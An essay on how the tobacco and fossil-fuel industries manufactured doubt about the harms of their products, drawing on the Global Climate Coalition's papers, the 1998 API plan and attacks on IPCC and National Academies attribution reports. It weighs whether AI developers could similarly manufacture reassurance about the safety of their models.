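# Manufactured Doubt in Climate Science and the Risk of Manufactured Reassurance about AI Safety

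## What manufactured doubt and manufactured reassurance mean

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a harm that an interested party creates or exaggerates beyond what the evidence warrants. In the best-known modern case, fossil-fuel companies and their allies worked for decades to cast doubt on the finding that human emissions cause global warming. Manufactured reassurance is confidence in the safety of something that an interested party creates or exaggerates beyond what the evidence warrants. Developers, the companies that build and release advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, could have a use for it because they stand to gain if experts and the public believe their systems are safe.

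Both definitions depend on what the evidence warrants, so judging a particular case requires a dated record of how much researchers knew and how sure they were. Climate science has an unusually good record of this kind.

### Attribution and the IPCC's five statements

Attribution means establishing how much of an observed change is due to a given cause, such as how much of global warming is due to human emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988, distinguished attribution from detection in its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers*. Detection means demonstrating that a change is highly unusual in a statistical sense, without establishing its cause. Attribution goes further and establishes cause and effect, which includes testing competing explanations.

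*Frequently Asked Questions*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, describes the central test for lay readers. Researchers run climate models over the period since 1850 with only natural influences (the sun, volcanic eruptions and internal swings such as El Niño). They then run them with greenhouse gases and with aerosols (small airborne particles that on average cool the surface) separately, and with everything together. Only the runs that include human influences reproduce the warming that thermometers recorded. A second check is how temperature has changed with height. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, and in 1995 the IPCC had already judged the vertical pattern inconsistent with what the sun or volcanoes would produce.

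Natural variability can obscure the climate's long-term direction over short periods. Allan and colleagues compare the climate to a person walking a dog, with natural variability as the dog. You can't tell much about where the pair is heading from the dog's position over a few steps, but over a long walk the dog follows its owner. Between 1850 and 2019, natural variability contributed somewhere between −0.23°C and +0.23°C, against an observed warming of about 1.1°C. Event attribution, a younger branch of the field, estimates how much climate change altered the likelihood or severity of a single heat wave, flood or storm.

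None of this was possible in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. The IPCC's *Working Group I*, a later account of that period, explains that the models were at an early stage and agreed only partly with observations, researchers knew too little about natural variability, and long, reliable temperature series were scarce. By 1995 modellers had begun to include sulphate aerosols, run simulations of many centuries without outside disturbance to see how much the climate varies on its own, and started to compare whole patterns of change instead of a single global average. That work led to the first positive statement on the human role, which each later assessment made firmer.

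| Year | What the IPCC concluded about the human role | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Human-made greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 90% |
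| 2013 | Human influence was "extremely likely" the "dominant cause" of warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | None: a statement of fact |

The team led by Benjamin Santer hedged its 1995 sentence heavily, writing that the expected signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability" and listing what it could not yet quantify. Opponents nevertheless accused Santer of political tampering, as Scientific American's *What Have Climate Scientists Learned from 20-Year Fight with Deniers?* recounts.

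Albritton, Allen and colleagues (2001), in *Summary for Policymakers*, defined "likely" as a 66–90% chance that a result is true and "very likely" as a 90–99% chance. The IPCC (2007) upgraded its finding on the human role in warming to "very likely" and set the new sentence beside the old one to show the change. Alexander, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Summary for Policymakers*, used "extremely likely" for the human role but already called the warming itself "unequivocal", under a rule that lets IPCC authors state a finding as fact where the evidence allows. In 2021, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* applied "unequivocal" to the human role as well.

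The five sentences do not all make the same claim. The 2021 sentence expresses the most certainty, but it doesn't state how much of the warming humans caused, and it would still be true if they had caused only half. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021) separately estimates human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C and a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. Observed warming over the same period was 0.9°C to 1.2°C, and natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. Humans therefore caused close to all of the warming, though the exact amount is uncertain.

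Governments also influence the wording, since their delegates approve each summary line by line. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, a comparison of the assessments for the website Carbon Brief, reports that Luxembourg's delegates proposed "unequivocal" and that Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small edit. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) describes consensus-based science as inherently somewhat conservative. The statements produced by a procedure like this are more likely to lag behind the evidence than to go beyond it.

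This record makes it possible to compare a claim with the IPCC's findings at the time. Someone who wrote in 1991 that nobody had yet established a human cause agreed with the IPCC, but someone who wrote the same in 2008 was contradicting a finding that the panel held with more than 90% confidence. Even the second writer may have been sincere or out of date. The doubt counts as manufactured only if an interested party also created or inflated it.

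### The tobacco origin

Historians usually trace the deliberate production of doubt to the American cigarette industry. On 4 January 1954, the industry responded to experiments on mice that linked smoking with cancer by running a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the industry archive at the University of California, San Francisco, lists 14 tobacco companies and trade associations as sponsors and gives the intended audience as 43 million Americans.

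Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the advertisement, which is mild in tone. The tobacco companies granted that "doctors of professional standing" had done the experiments, but told readers that cancer researchers did not regard the results as conclusive and that eminent doctors had publicly questioned their significance. In the same advertisement, they assured smokers that cigarettes were safe and promised to support impartial research. The founding document of manufactured doubt was therefore also meant to reassure, and the industry seems to have seen no tension between the two aims.

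Fifteen years later, in 1969, someone in the tobacco industry described the method in a nine-page paper titled *Smoking and Health Proposal*, which contains the line "Doubt is our product". Retellings disagree about which company was behind the paper, and many name none: the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, credits "a tobacco executive", and Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) mentions only an industry memo. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the paper is in the Brown & Williamson collection, under document numbers 690010951 to 690010959, next to an order for the project from John Burgard, the company's executive vice president for sales and public relations. The attribution to Brown & Williamson is therefore fairly secure, but the author is less certain. SourceWatch suggests the brand marketing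 supervisor Robert Pittman as an educated guess.

The paper proposed printing editorial text about smoking and disease inside cigarette ads. Its author reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and also "the means of establishing a controversy". Once a controversy existed, the company could put across what the author called the real facts. Brown & Williamson later developed such ads for its KOOL brand and tested the copy on focus groups.

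A confidential memo from May 1972 shows what those facts might look like. Fred Panzer sent it to Horace Kornegay, a fellow official of the tobacco industry's trade association, and Landman's *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* reprints parts of it. Panzer suggested arguing that smokers differ from non-smokers in heredity, constitution, habits and the pressure they live under, and that science keeps finding other contributors to the same illnesses, such as air pollution, viruses, food additives and hazards at work. Much of this was true, but none of it bore on whether cigarettes also cause cancer. Panzer still thought millions of people would be receptive to the message that other explanations were "at least as possible".

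The cigarette companies later reversed their position. Medical Xpress quotes the historian Robert Proctor, who spoke at a symposium in February 2007, on how they had defended themselves against lawsuits from sick smokers by arguing that everyone had always known the danger, so smokers had only themselves to blame. That defence is hard to reconcile with half a century of insisting that the question was open, unless the companies took each position because it helped them at the time.

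Other industries adopted the same methods, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has collected cases from fossil fuels to professional sports. It adds that most companies don't use these methods.

### Two errors, and how true facts can produce either

| | Denying a real harm | Certifying an unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| False belief that results | The danger is unproven | Experts have established safety |
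| What an interested party supplies | Doubt | Reassurance |
| When it pays | An activity may go on until someone proves harm | A product must wait until someone shows it is safe |
| True facts that can mislead | Other causes, unusual years, open questions | The tests that went well, without the rest |

Both columns describe people acting as if something dangerous were safe. The third row explains why the messages differ. Cigarettes and coal were already on sale, so unresolved disagreement among experts helped the sellers. When a product needs approval before it can be sold, the same disagreement keeps it off the market, so the seller needs experts to agree that it is safe. An AI developer can benefit from doubt about reported harms from a model it has already released, and from reassurance if its next model requires permission.

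Reassurance is probably harder to manufacture than doubt, because a few credentialed dissenters can sustain a controversy or break a consensus. A party that wanted a false consensus would have to influence the evidence most experts rely on, or influence who counts as an expert.

Manufactured doubt and manufactured reassurance can both rest on accurate statements. The temperature record provides an example of doubt. Alexander and colleagues reported that the world warmed by 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and 2012, less than half the rate of 0.12°C since 1951. Anyone who wanted to argue that warming had nearly stopped could quote the first number accurately. But 1998 began with a strong El Niño, which made the starting point unusually hot. In a footnote, Alexander and colleagues also gave the trends for 15-year periods with earlier starts: 0.13°C per decade from 1995, 0.14°C from 1996 (nearly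 three times the trend from 1998) and 0.07°C from 1997. Eyring and colleagues later found that the slowdown was temporary, and that better data had made even the 1998–2012 trend larger than earlier estimates.

Manufactured reassurance usually relies on selective disclosure, which means publishing true results while withholding others so that the published set misleads. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists it among the ways companies counterfeit science. Suppose a developer runs twenty independent tests of whether a model will assist with a cyberattack, the model assists in four, and the developer publishes only the other sixteen. A casual reader concludes that the model never assists, while a careful reader allows for the small sample and calculates a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 17%. Even that limit is below the 20% rate in the full set, because the calculation assumes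 that no results were withheld. Selective disclosure can mislead without the funding effect, which is the tendency of studies funded by an interested party to reach conclusions that favour it, although the two can work together.

### Why a consensus on AI safety is worth having

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until both scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the early supporters. The Future of Life Institute soon counted more than 15,000 signatures, and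 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later reported over 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates.

The statement has no legal force. Its structure matters all the same, because it puts the burden of proof where the right-hand column of the table has it. Under such a rule a scientific consensus would work like a key, and it would be valuable to whoever wanted the ban lifted. The second condition invites the kind of effort that the tobacco companies directed at newspaper readers. (People who wanted the ban to last forever would have the opposite motive, to keep experts from agreeing however good the evidence became.)

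The text does not specify who would determine that a consensus exists, or how broad it must be. The IPCC had a published scale of likelihoods and a procedure for approving each sentence, and it still took 26 years to go from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" to calling it "unequivocal". For AI, the standard for judging consensus is unsettled, so an interested party has more room to influence the conclusion.

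A motive is not evidence of a campaign, though. The proof of the tobacco industry's campaign includes a written plan and the advertisements that resulted from it. The fossil-fuel industry's campaign is also documented, partly in the industry's own papers. For AI, the term "manufactured reassurance" so far refers only to a risk. Anyone who accuses a developer of manufacturing reassurance has to show that public confidence exceeded what the evidence warranted and that the developer helped cause that excess confidence.

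## Internal documents: what the fossil-fuel industry planned

Much of what is known about how American companies planned to contest climate science in the 1990s comes from documents that were not meant for the public. These are the papers of a single lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, and a draft campaign plan that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated in April 1998.

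### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, started the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned Congress about warming. In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructs the group's history from archives, tax filings, testimony and interviews. He counts 16 member organisations at the start and 79 at the peak in June 1991. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45% of the members on average, and oil and gas companies about 15%, though the big oil companies were also represented through the American Petroleum Institute. These figures don't support the description of the group as dominated by Exxon, which is repeated in *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, a profile by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate denial, but nobody outside the group knows who held power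 in it.

The Coalition was cheap to run. Members paid between $2,500 and $10,000 each in 1994, and its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million. In September 1997 it joined several trade associations in a separate $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty meant to make rich countries cut their emissions. That campaign focused on the price of petrol, so casting doubt on the science was only part of the effort, and probably not the most expensive part.

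The Global Climate Coalition's doubt came mostly from its Science and Technology Assessment Committee. The Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a watchdog organisation's review of the group's papers, identifies the committee's co-chairs as Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, and Porter Womeldorff of the utility Illinois Power. Womeldorff listed sources of uncertainty in the IPCC's work (climate models, sea level, the sun, carbon dioxide and the temperature record) and arranged for members to write up each one. These uncertainties were real, and the IPCC discussed them too, but the committee collected them and left out most of what researchers had settled.

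### The primer of December 1995

Bernstein completed a draft primer on climate science for the Coalition in the same month that the IPCC published its "discernible human influence" sentence. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied" (Climate Files, *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*).

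Bernstein also reviewed what he called the contrarian theories, the arguments of the few scientists who rejected the mainstream account. Richard Lindzen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued in 1990 that the models were wrong to predict more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, at every level of the lower atmosphere, as SourceWatch's *Climate change skeptics/common claims and rebuttal* reports from the draft. Bernstein called the work of Lindzen and of another critic, Patrick Michaels, "not convincing". He thought the theories raised interesting questions, but they "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model".

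Members of the Global Climate Coalition removed those last five pages before releasing the primer. In its bulletin for the same month, the Coalition cited Lindzen and Michaels and said "no credible scientific evidence exists" that human activity had caused climatic changes. A year later it attributed "most, if not all, of the observed warming" to a natural trend that had begun about 400 years earlier. The Coalition's *Climate Models Issues and Challenges* (1997) told policymakers that model projections could not provide reliable information for policy.

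Some accounts of the primer overstate its claims. Bernstein's famous line describes a physical mechanism and its potential impact, but leaves open how much warming humans had already caused. In the same draft, the committee objected that the IPCC's "discernible" sentence went beyond what current knowledge could justify. The text it later approved described claims of a significant human impact to date as apparently "unsubstantiated". Brulle writes that the Coalition's scientists had treated human-driven climate change as an established fact, which is stronger than the primer's wording supports.

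The New York Times had to correct its account of the primer. Its reporter Andrew Revkin revealed the document on the front page in April 2009, under a headline saying that industry had ignored its scientists. He contrasted it with a public "backgrounder" in which the Coalition disputed the science. A reader then pointed out a later backgrounder that matched the scientists' conclusion. The Coalition had distributed it in 1998, and some form of it existed as early as 1995. According to SEJournal, Revkin called the story his worst misstep in 26 years but maintained that his point about the removal of the critique of contrarian arguments "still stands".

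I think that's the right residue.

The deletion matters more than the quotation because the Coalition kept promoting the scientists who held the rival theories after its own expert had advised it that those theories failed.

### Working inside the IPCC

The Coalition also tried to influence the IPCC's reports before publication. Between 1994 and 1996 it spent $182,650 on what it called an IPCC tracker fund, according to DeSmog's *How Big Oil Tried to Capture the UN Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. It asked member companies to nominate employees as IPCC authors and contributors, and sent committee members to IPCC meetings to lobby the scientists.

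The Coalition's clearest success was with wording it proposed to let IPCC authors draw on a wider range of evidence in technical papers, including work the Coalition favoured. According to its minutes, the IPCC "accepted almost in its entirety" the suggested text, with "assistance from several countries". The success was small because technical papers only restate material from the main assessments, and the IPCC had published just six of them in 30 years.

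An earlier attempt failed. In 1990 Brian Flannery, an Exxon employee representing an international oil-industry association, questioned a draft IPCC finding that stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would require emission cuts of 60 to 80 percent. Climatologists from Britain, Germany and the United States responded, and none agreed with him. This account comes from Jeremy Leggett's eyewitness memoir, as reported by Drilled, a climate news outlet.

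Industry was more involved in the economics. Drilled reports that David Montgomery, who had led a study of carbon taxes for the American Petroleum Institute, was a principal author of one chapter in the 1995 assessment and a lead author of another. Flannery became a lead author of the next assessment. Paul Bernstein (not the Bernstein connected with the primer), who built an economic model with Montgomery, later said it bothered him that "our analysis just talked about the costs". Bernstein was criticising the modelling, and his remark doesn't establish that Montgomery biased an IPCC chapter.

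The IPCC openly accepts industry authors for their expertise. Its head of communications, Jonathan Lynn, told DeSmog that a single author would struggle to impose a reading of the literature that colleagues didn't support. Nominating an employee is therefore not improper in itself, but concealing the connection is harder to defend. The Climate Investigations Center counted 45 delegates with ties to the Coalition at the 1996 UN climate treaty conference in Geneva, and 17 of them wore the badges of eight other organisations.

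### The American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan

*Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) set out a campaign that 13 people had drafted at a workshop. Joe Walker, who handled public relations for the American Petroleum Institute, listed contributors including employees of Exxon, Chevron and the utility Southern Company, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* notes a later dispute over whether one listed participant, Candace Crandall, had been involved.

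The group thought industry had made a tactical mistake by fighting the Kyoto Protocol on cost and conceding the science. It also considered a new Charlton Research survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused climate change. The drafters planned to take that message to several audiences.

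| Programme | Audience | Planned means | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media relations | Journalists and, through them, the public | Five newly recruited scientists, press kits, opinion columns, talk radio | $600,000 plus advertising |
| Global Climate Science Data Center | Congress, journalists, industry | Staff on loan from companies, up to 20 scientists as advisers, research contracts, grants for advocacy | $5 million over at least two years |
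| Direct outreach | Congress, state officials, business leaders, teachers and pupils | Briefings and school materials | $300,000 |

Walker wrote that victory would come when average citizens and the media "understand" uncertainties in climate science and that recognition becomes "conventional wisdom". Supporters of the treaty would also have to appear "out of touch with reality". The organisers planned to recruit five independent scientists without a long record in the climate debate and train them for media work. The drafters described the data centre as an alternative to the IPCC. Their suggested measures of progress included the share of articles questioning climate science, the number of radio appearances by scientists who questioned it, and the number of teachers and pupils reached. They had decided in advance what the public should believe, regardless of any new findings.

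The plan differs from the tobacco paper that called doubt a product, because Walker's group claimed that most "true climate scientists" agreed with it, and some members may have believed this. The memo proves an intention to spread uncertainty, but not that everyone involved knew the uncertainty was exaggerated. The Coalition's papers offer a little evidence on this point. Robert Gehri of Southern Company, who helped draft the plan, had sat on the Coalition's science committee in 1997, but it is not known whether he ever read the deleted pages.

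It's also unclear how much of the plan anyone carried out. An industry official passed it to the National Environmental Trust, a group campaigning for the treaty, which gave it to The New York Times within weeks. In the Times article, reprinted in the Congressional Record as *Industrial Group Plans to Battle Climate Treaty* (1998), Walker called the plan "very, very tentative" and said nobody had yet asked executives to pay for it. Industry representatives confirmed that the papers were authentic but said the participating organisations had not formally approved them. The Trust's president expected the exposure to ruin fundraising for the plan. Brulle found no evidence of a significant public relations campaign in 1998 by the Coalition or its advertising partner. One former official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there" because member companies thought the Senate would block the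 treaty anyway.

Even if nobody funded it, the plan in this 1998 memo belongs to a pattern that was at least seven years old. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, the researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted a 1991 strategy by coal and utility companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

### Research money that readers did not know about

Southern Company also appears in the best-known case of undisclosed funding. In February 2015 The New York Times reported on grants to Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who attributed recent warming largely to the sun. Greenpeace had obtained the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Soon had accepted more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests over about a decade and had not disclosed that conflict of interest in at least 11 papers since 2008. In reports to his funders he listed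 papers as "deliverables". Southern Company's agreement with the Smithsonian entitled the company to see work before publication and barred the Smithsonian from naming it as a funder without permission.

Soon replied in a statement released by the Heartland Institute that money had never motivated his scientific papers and that he had never hidden his grants. He offered to disclose more if journals applied the same rule to every author. The records show that readers of those papers lacked information they needed to judge them, but not whether the money changed his conclusions, since a company can also fund someone who already agrees with it.

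The Coalition funded research in a similar way. In 1996 an Exxon scientist advised the Coalition's science committee to find scientific leaders with "diverse" views on climate and health and to criticise predictive models. The committee looked for a spokesman with a medical degree, apparently without success, and then paid the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank, to write a report. The Coalition secured editorial discretion over the final text, according to the Climate Investigations Center. In 1997 the think tank published a report on climate change and health. It called the link between them hypothetical and disclosed no industry funding. The surviving papers don't include the commissioned text, so the evidence that this was the same report is that its subject and description match.

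### How the papers came to light

Most of the science committee's papers became public because car dealers sued officials in Vermont and California, and the other side obtained the papers during the litigation. A carmakers' association that belonged to the committee had received many of them. The Coalition had at least seven specialised committees, and Brulle could learn little about what most of them did. Histories of the Coalition may therefore overstate the science committee's importance within it. The 1998 plan became public because one insider leaked it. An unknown number of other plans, and of meetings at which somebody argued for candour, are missing from the record.

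The primer reached the front page more than 13 years after Bernstein wrote it and seven years after the Coalition disbanded. If an AI developer were planning to manufacture reassurance, outsiders might wait just as long for proof. The absence of such a document today would therefore be only weak evidence that no plan exists, though it would not suggest that there is one.

Internal papers are poor evidence of how much influence the industry had, because the people who wrote them often had reasons to exaggerate it. The Coalition's public relations firm boasted in promotional material that it had "turned the tide" on press coverage. In 2001 State Department staff prepared a note for a meeting with the Coalition, with the line that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". The line is evidence that the Coalition had access, but a diplomat might also say it to please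 a guest. The Coalition seems to have achieved less on the science. A former IPCC official told Brulle that its attack on Benjamin Santer and the 1995 report was "totally ineffective".

The companies usually reply that their critics cherry-pick quotations. ExxonMobil has described the use of its leaked documents as a campaign by "activists and trial lawyers" to misrepresent its position and research, DeSmog reports. In 2003 a spokesman defended the company's support for groups that questioned mainstream climate science as an attempt to "broaden the debate". The complaint about cherry-picking has some merit for the primer, whose best-known sentence sounds like a fuller admission alone than in context. But the full draft also contains the five pages that the Coalition cut, and those pages make the Coalition's public conduct look worse.

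## Two attacks on attribution reports: the IPCC in 1996 and the US National Academies in 2026

The Global Climate Coalition's attack on the IPCC's second assessment focused on Chapter 8, which covered detection and attribution and supplied the evidence for the 1995 sentence about a "discernible human influence". In May 1996 the Coalition accused the chapter's authors of rewriting it for political reasons. Almost thirty years later, allies of the oil industry accused a US National Academies panel, which was preparing a report on event attribution, of advocating for climate lawsuits. In both cases the opponents attacked procedure more than physics, and enough drafts, rules and emails survive to test their charges.

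### The evidence behind Chapter 8

Until the mid-1990s, critics had a fair point against the climate models. Models that included only carbon dioxide implied that the Earth should have warmed by 1°C over the previous century, and thermometers showed about half of that. The models also put more of the warming in the Northern Hemisphere than observers had found there. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, give the fullest account of the dispute and grant that Patrick Michaels, whom the Coalition often cited, had been right about the mismatch.

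The "fingerprint" method identifies the causes of warming by the pattern each leaves across the globe and up through the atmosphere. The stratosphere has cooled, for instance, which fits warming by greenhouse gases but not by a brighter sun. Sulphate aerosols from burning coal and oil cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere, by day and especially in summer. Researchers calculate the pattern that a given mix of causes should produce, then measure how closely observed temperatures match it over time. If the human influence is real and growing, the match should improve, whereas a chance resemblance should come and go. Once modellers included sulphates as well as greenhouse gases, their models no longer overstated warming in the north, and the match with observations did improve over time.

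On its own, the match had roughly a 10 percent chance of being a coincidence. The authors therefore considered it alongside other evidence, such as tree rings, glacier deposits and ice cores, which suggest that a natural swing of half a degree in a century happens perhaps once in a thousand years. Stephen Schneider personally estimated an 80 to 90 percent likelihood that natural variability had not caused the warming, which is about as much confidence as "the balance of evidence suggests" conveys.

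### Madrid and the edits that followed

In July 1995 Benjamin Santer, the chapter's convening lead author, presented the new results to about 70 scientists in Asheville, North Carolina. The session lasted hours, and about a dozen of them then spent most of the evening on one paragraph of the summary. The IPCC circulated a draft dated 9 October, and delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid from 27 to 29 November.

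The delegates had two different jobs there. They had to "approve" the summary word by word, and they had to "accept" the chapters, which meant certifying that the authors had responded properly to review, without voting on each sentence. Saudi Arabia led the opposition to Chapter 8. According to Edwards and Schneider, its delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the Coalition's representative. Kenya's delegate moved to drop the chapter entirely. The chair sent objectors and authors off to work on new language together, which took most of a day, and Saudi Arabia sent nobody. When the Saudis objected again to the revised text, the Kenyan, who had attended, told the meeting that he now thought the chapter well written. (Schneider sat next to him in the drafting group and reports the speech from memory.)

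Santer revised the chapter in early December, as authorised by John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group. The full IPCC accepted the whole assessment, including the revised chapter, in Rome later that month. Two of Santer's changes later caused controversy. He cut the chapter's concluding summary, because no other chapter had both an executive summary and a concluding one, and moved about half of its content into the section before it. He also rewrote a passage on when scientists would be able to attribute climate change to humans.

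| | Draft of 9 October 1995 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| The question | When "detection and unambiguous attribution" will occur | When detection and attribution are likely to occur |
| The direct answer | "We do not know" | The answer "must be subjective" |
| Range of opinion | None given | Some scientists think the uncertainties rule out any answer, while others claim confident detection already |
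| Unambiguous attribution | Date unknown | Few would argue that it had happened or was likely within a few years |
| Overall assessment | Results "point towards a human influence on climate" | In the summary: a "discernible human influence" |

Santer, Wigley and colleagues (1996) explained in *Reply to Energy Daily Article* that the draft had conflated detection and attribution, which confused people in Madrid. The new passage is more informative but less blunt. It replaces a flat admission of ignorance with a statement that some experts thought detection had already happened, and it still concedes that unambiguous attribution lay in the future.

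### The "scientific cleansing" charge

The Coalition issued a press release claiming that the authors had made unauthorised changes and suppressed uncertainty, which it called "scientific cleansing". On 22 May 1996 the trade paper Energy Daily ran the story. Its reporter contrasted "We do not know" with the new passage, but stopped quoting the passage before the sentences about unambiguous attribution. Santer and colleagues pointed out that this made it look as if the authors had hidden the admission. They also noted that more than four and a half pages of the published chapter dealt specifically with uncertainties.

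On 12 June the Wall Street Journal published "A Major Deception on Global Warming" by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz wrote that he had never witnessed a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He had not attended the IPCC meetings, and he did not ask Santer or anyone else at the IPCC whether the edits were authorised. Fred Singer, a contrarian who had been in Madrid, added in a letter to the Journal that the authors had "tampered with" the chapter for political purposes.

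Santer and some 40 IPCC scientists and officials replied that the rules had required the changes. The IPCC's chairman and the working group's two co-chairs backed them in a separate letter. Their letter quoted the US government's official review of the draft, which had called it "essential" that the authors modify their text after the discussion in Madrid.

In an editorial, the editors of *Nature* came closest to a neutral verdict. They judged the Coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but thought the edits might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions. The two versions of the passage support both judgements. The World Energy Council, another energy industry consortium, did not share the Coalition's view and wrote that a careful reader would find that the assessment had "retained scientific integrity".

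### Whether the authors broke the rules

Edwards and Schneider examined the IPCC's procedures and found that neither side was entirely right. The procedures required authors to respond to comments as fully as they could, and Santer's team reasonably took that to cover comments made in Madrid. But the procedures did not define when a chapter became final, and they neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Santer therefore overstated his case when he said the rules required the edits. Seitz was wrong to call the edits unauthorised, since Houghton had authorised them, and no IPCC member country ever supported the complaint.

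The complaint about peer review has slightly more merit. Hundreds of scientists had reviewed two further drafts after Asheville, far more scrutiny than any journal article gets, but nobody outside the chapter's team reviewed the December wording. Edwards and Schneider compare the December changes with an author's small corrections to page proofs. That comparison fits the redundant summary better than it fits the answer to the most contested question in the assessment, where a second look would have taken little effort. Schneider was also a party to the dispute, having taken part in the meetings and signed Santer's letter, but he and Edwards still concluded that the IPCC needed clearer rules.

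The attack came too late, or had too little effect, to change policy. On 17 July 1996 the US government announced at the climate conference in Geneva that it would support binding emission targets, and its representative quoted the assessment at length. Santer, however, spent most of that summer answering accusations instead of doing research.

### The panel on event attribution

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government under an 1863 charter. They first reviewed event attribution in 2016. In 2023 the National Science Foundation gave them nearly $100,000 towards a new study, and their report, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), lists the other sponsors: the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Academies' own Arthur L. Day Fund, two charities (the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons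 Foundation) and the investment banker Robert Litterman. The panel began with 15 members under James Hurrell, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University. Two left and one joined, so 14 people wrote the report. Eight of them study climate or weather, and the rest include engineers, social scientists and a law professor.

*Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) uses emails, request logs and tax filings to reconstruct most of what happened around the panel.

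| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2024 | The panel holds a private orientation meeting. Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, accuses the Academies of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation" |
| November 2024 | Argus Insight, an opposition research firm, begins requesting members' emails from public universities |
| 14 November 2024 | Monica Sanders, a law professor at Georgetown, resigns at the first public meeting |
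| 2 January 2025 | Energy in Depth, an oil industry website, attacks Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Academies remove Merner from the panel the same day |
| Late January 2025 | Albert Lin, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, joins |
| April 2026 | Republican leaders of the House science committee demand all records on how the Academies chose the members |
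| 14 July 2026 | Energy in Depth claims that the "fingerprints" of litigation activists are all over the report |
| 16 July 2026 | The Academies publish. The House committee sends a second letter that afternoon |

Argus made at least nine requests. It asked for members' correspondence with the Academies, with each other, and with lawyers and academics working on climate cases. It received hundreds of pages, including slides and briefing books from closed meetings. One member, the sociologist Kevin Smiley, learned from a reporter that his university had handed over his emails. In Hurrell's case, a lawyer for the Academies argued that records of the panel's deliberations were confidential because Hurrell was serving as an individual, not as a state employee.

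Sanders had once been a staff lawyer for Republicans in Congress, and in 2024 she was consulting on an international climate case. She told Hiar and colleagues that she expected conservative groups and the incoming administration to "go after" the panel, and that she didn't want her legal work to expose it to demands for documents. The panel therefore lost a member over the prospect of records requests.

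The industry's role is clear for one of these actors and less clear for the others. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, a lobby group, runs Energy in Depth. The American Enterprise Institute received $120,000 from the American Petroleum Institute in 2024 and $300,000 from a coal executive's foundation in 2021. It says it protects its scholars' independence, and Pielke says he calls "things like I see them". Nobody outside Argus seems to know who paid for its requests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fossil Fuel Industry Disinformation Attack* (2026) describes a history of work for fossil-fuel companies, but the only clients Hiar and colleagues could name were Republican politicians and the party's national committee. Argus's sales material mentions help with litigation for Fortune 100 companies.

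*Climate researchers navigate 'coordinated assault' on attribution science* (Clark, 2026) quotes Carly Phillips, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calling all this a "coordinated assault". Several groups, some of them with industry money, repeated the same accusation within weeks of each other. But the record contains no plan like the one that leaked from the American Petroleum Institute in 1998. A shared interest and a habit of reading each other's posts could explain much of the pattern.

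### The conflict-of-interest case, and the Academies' answer

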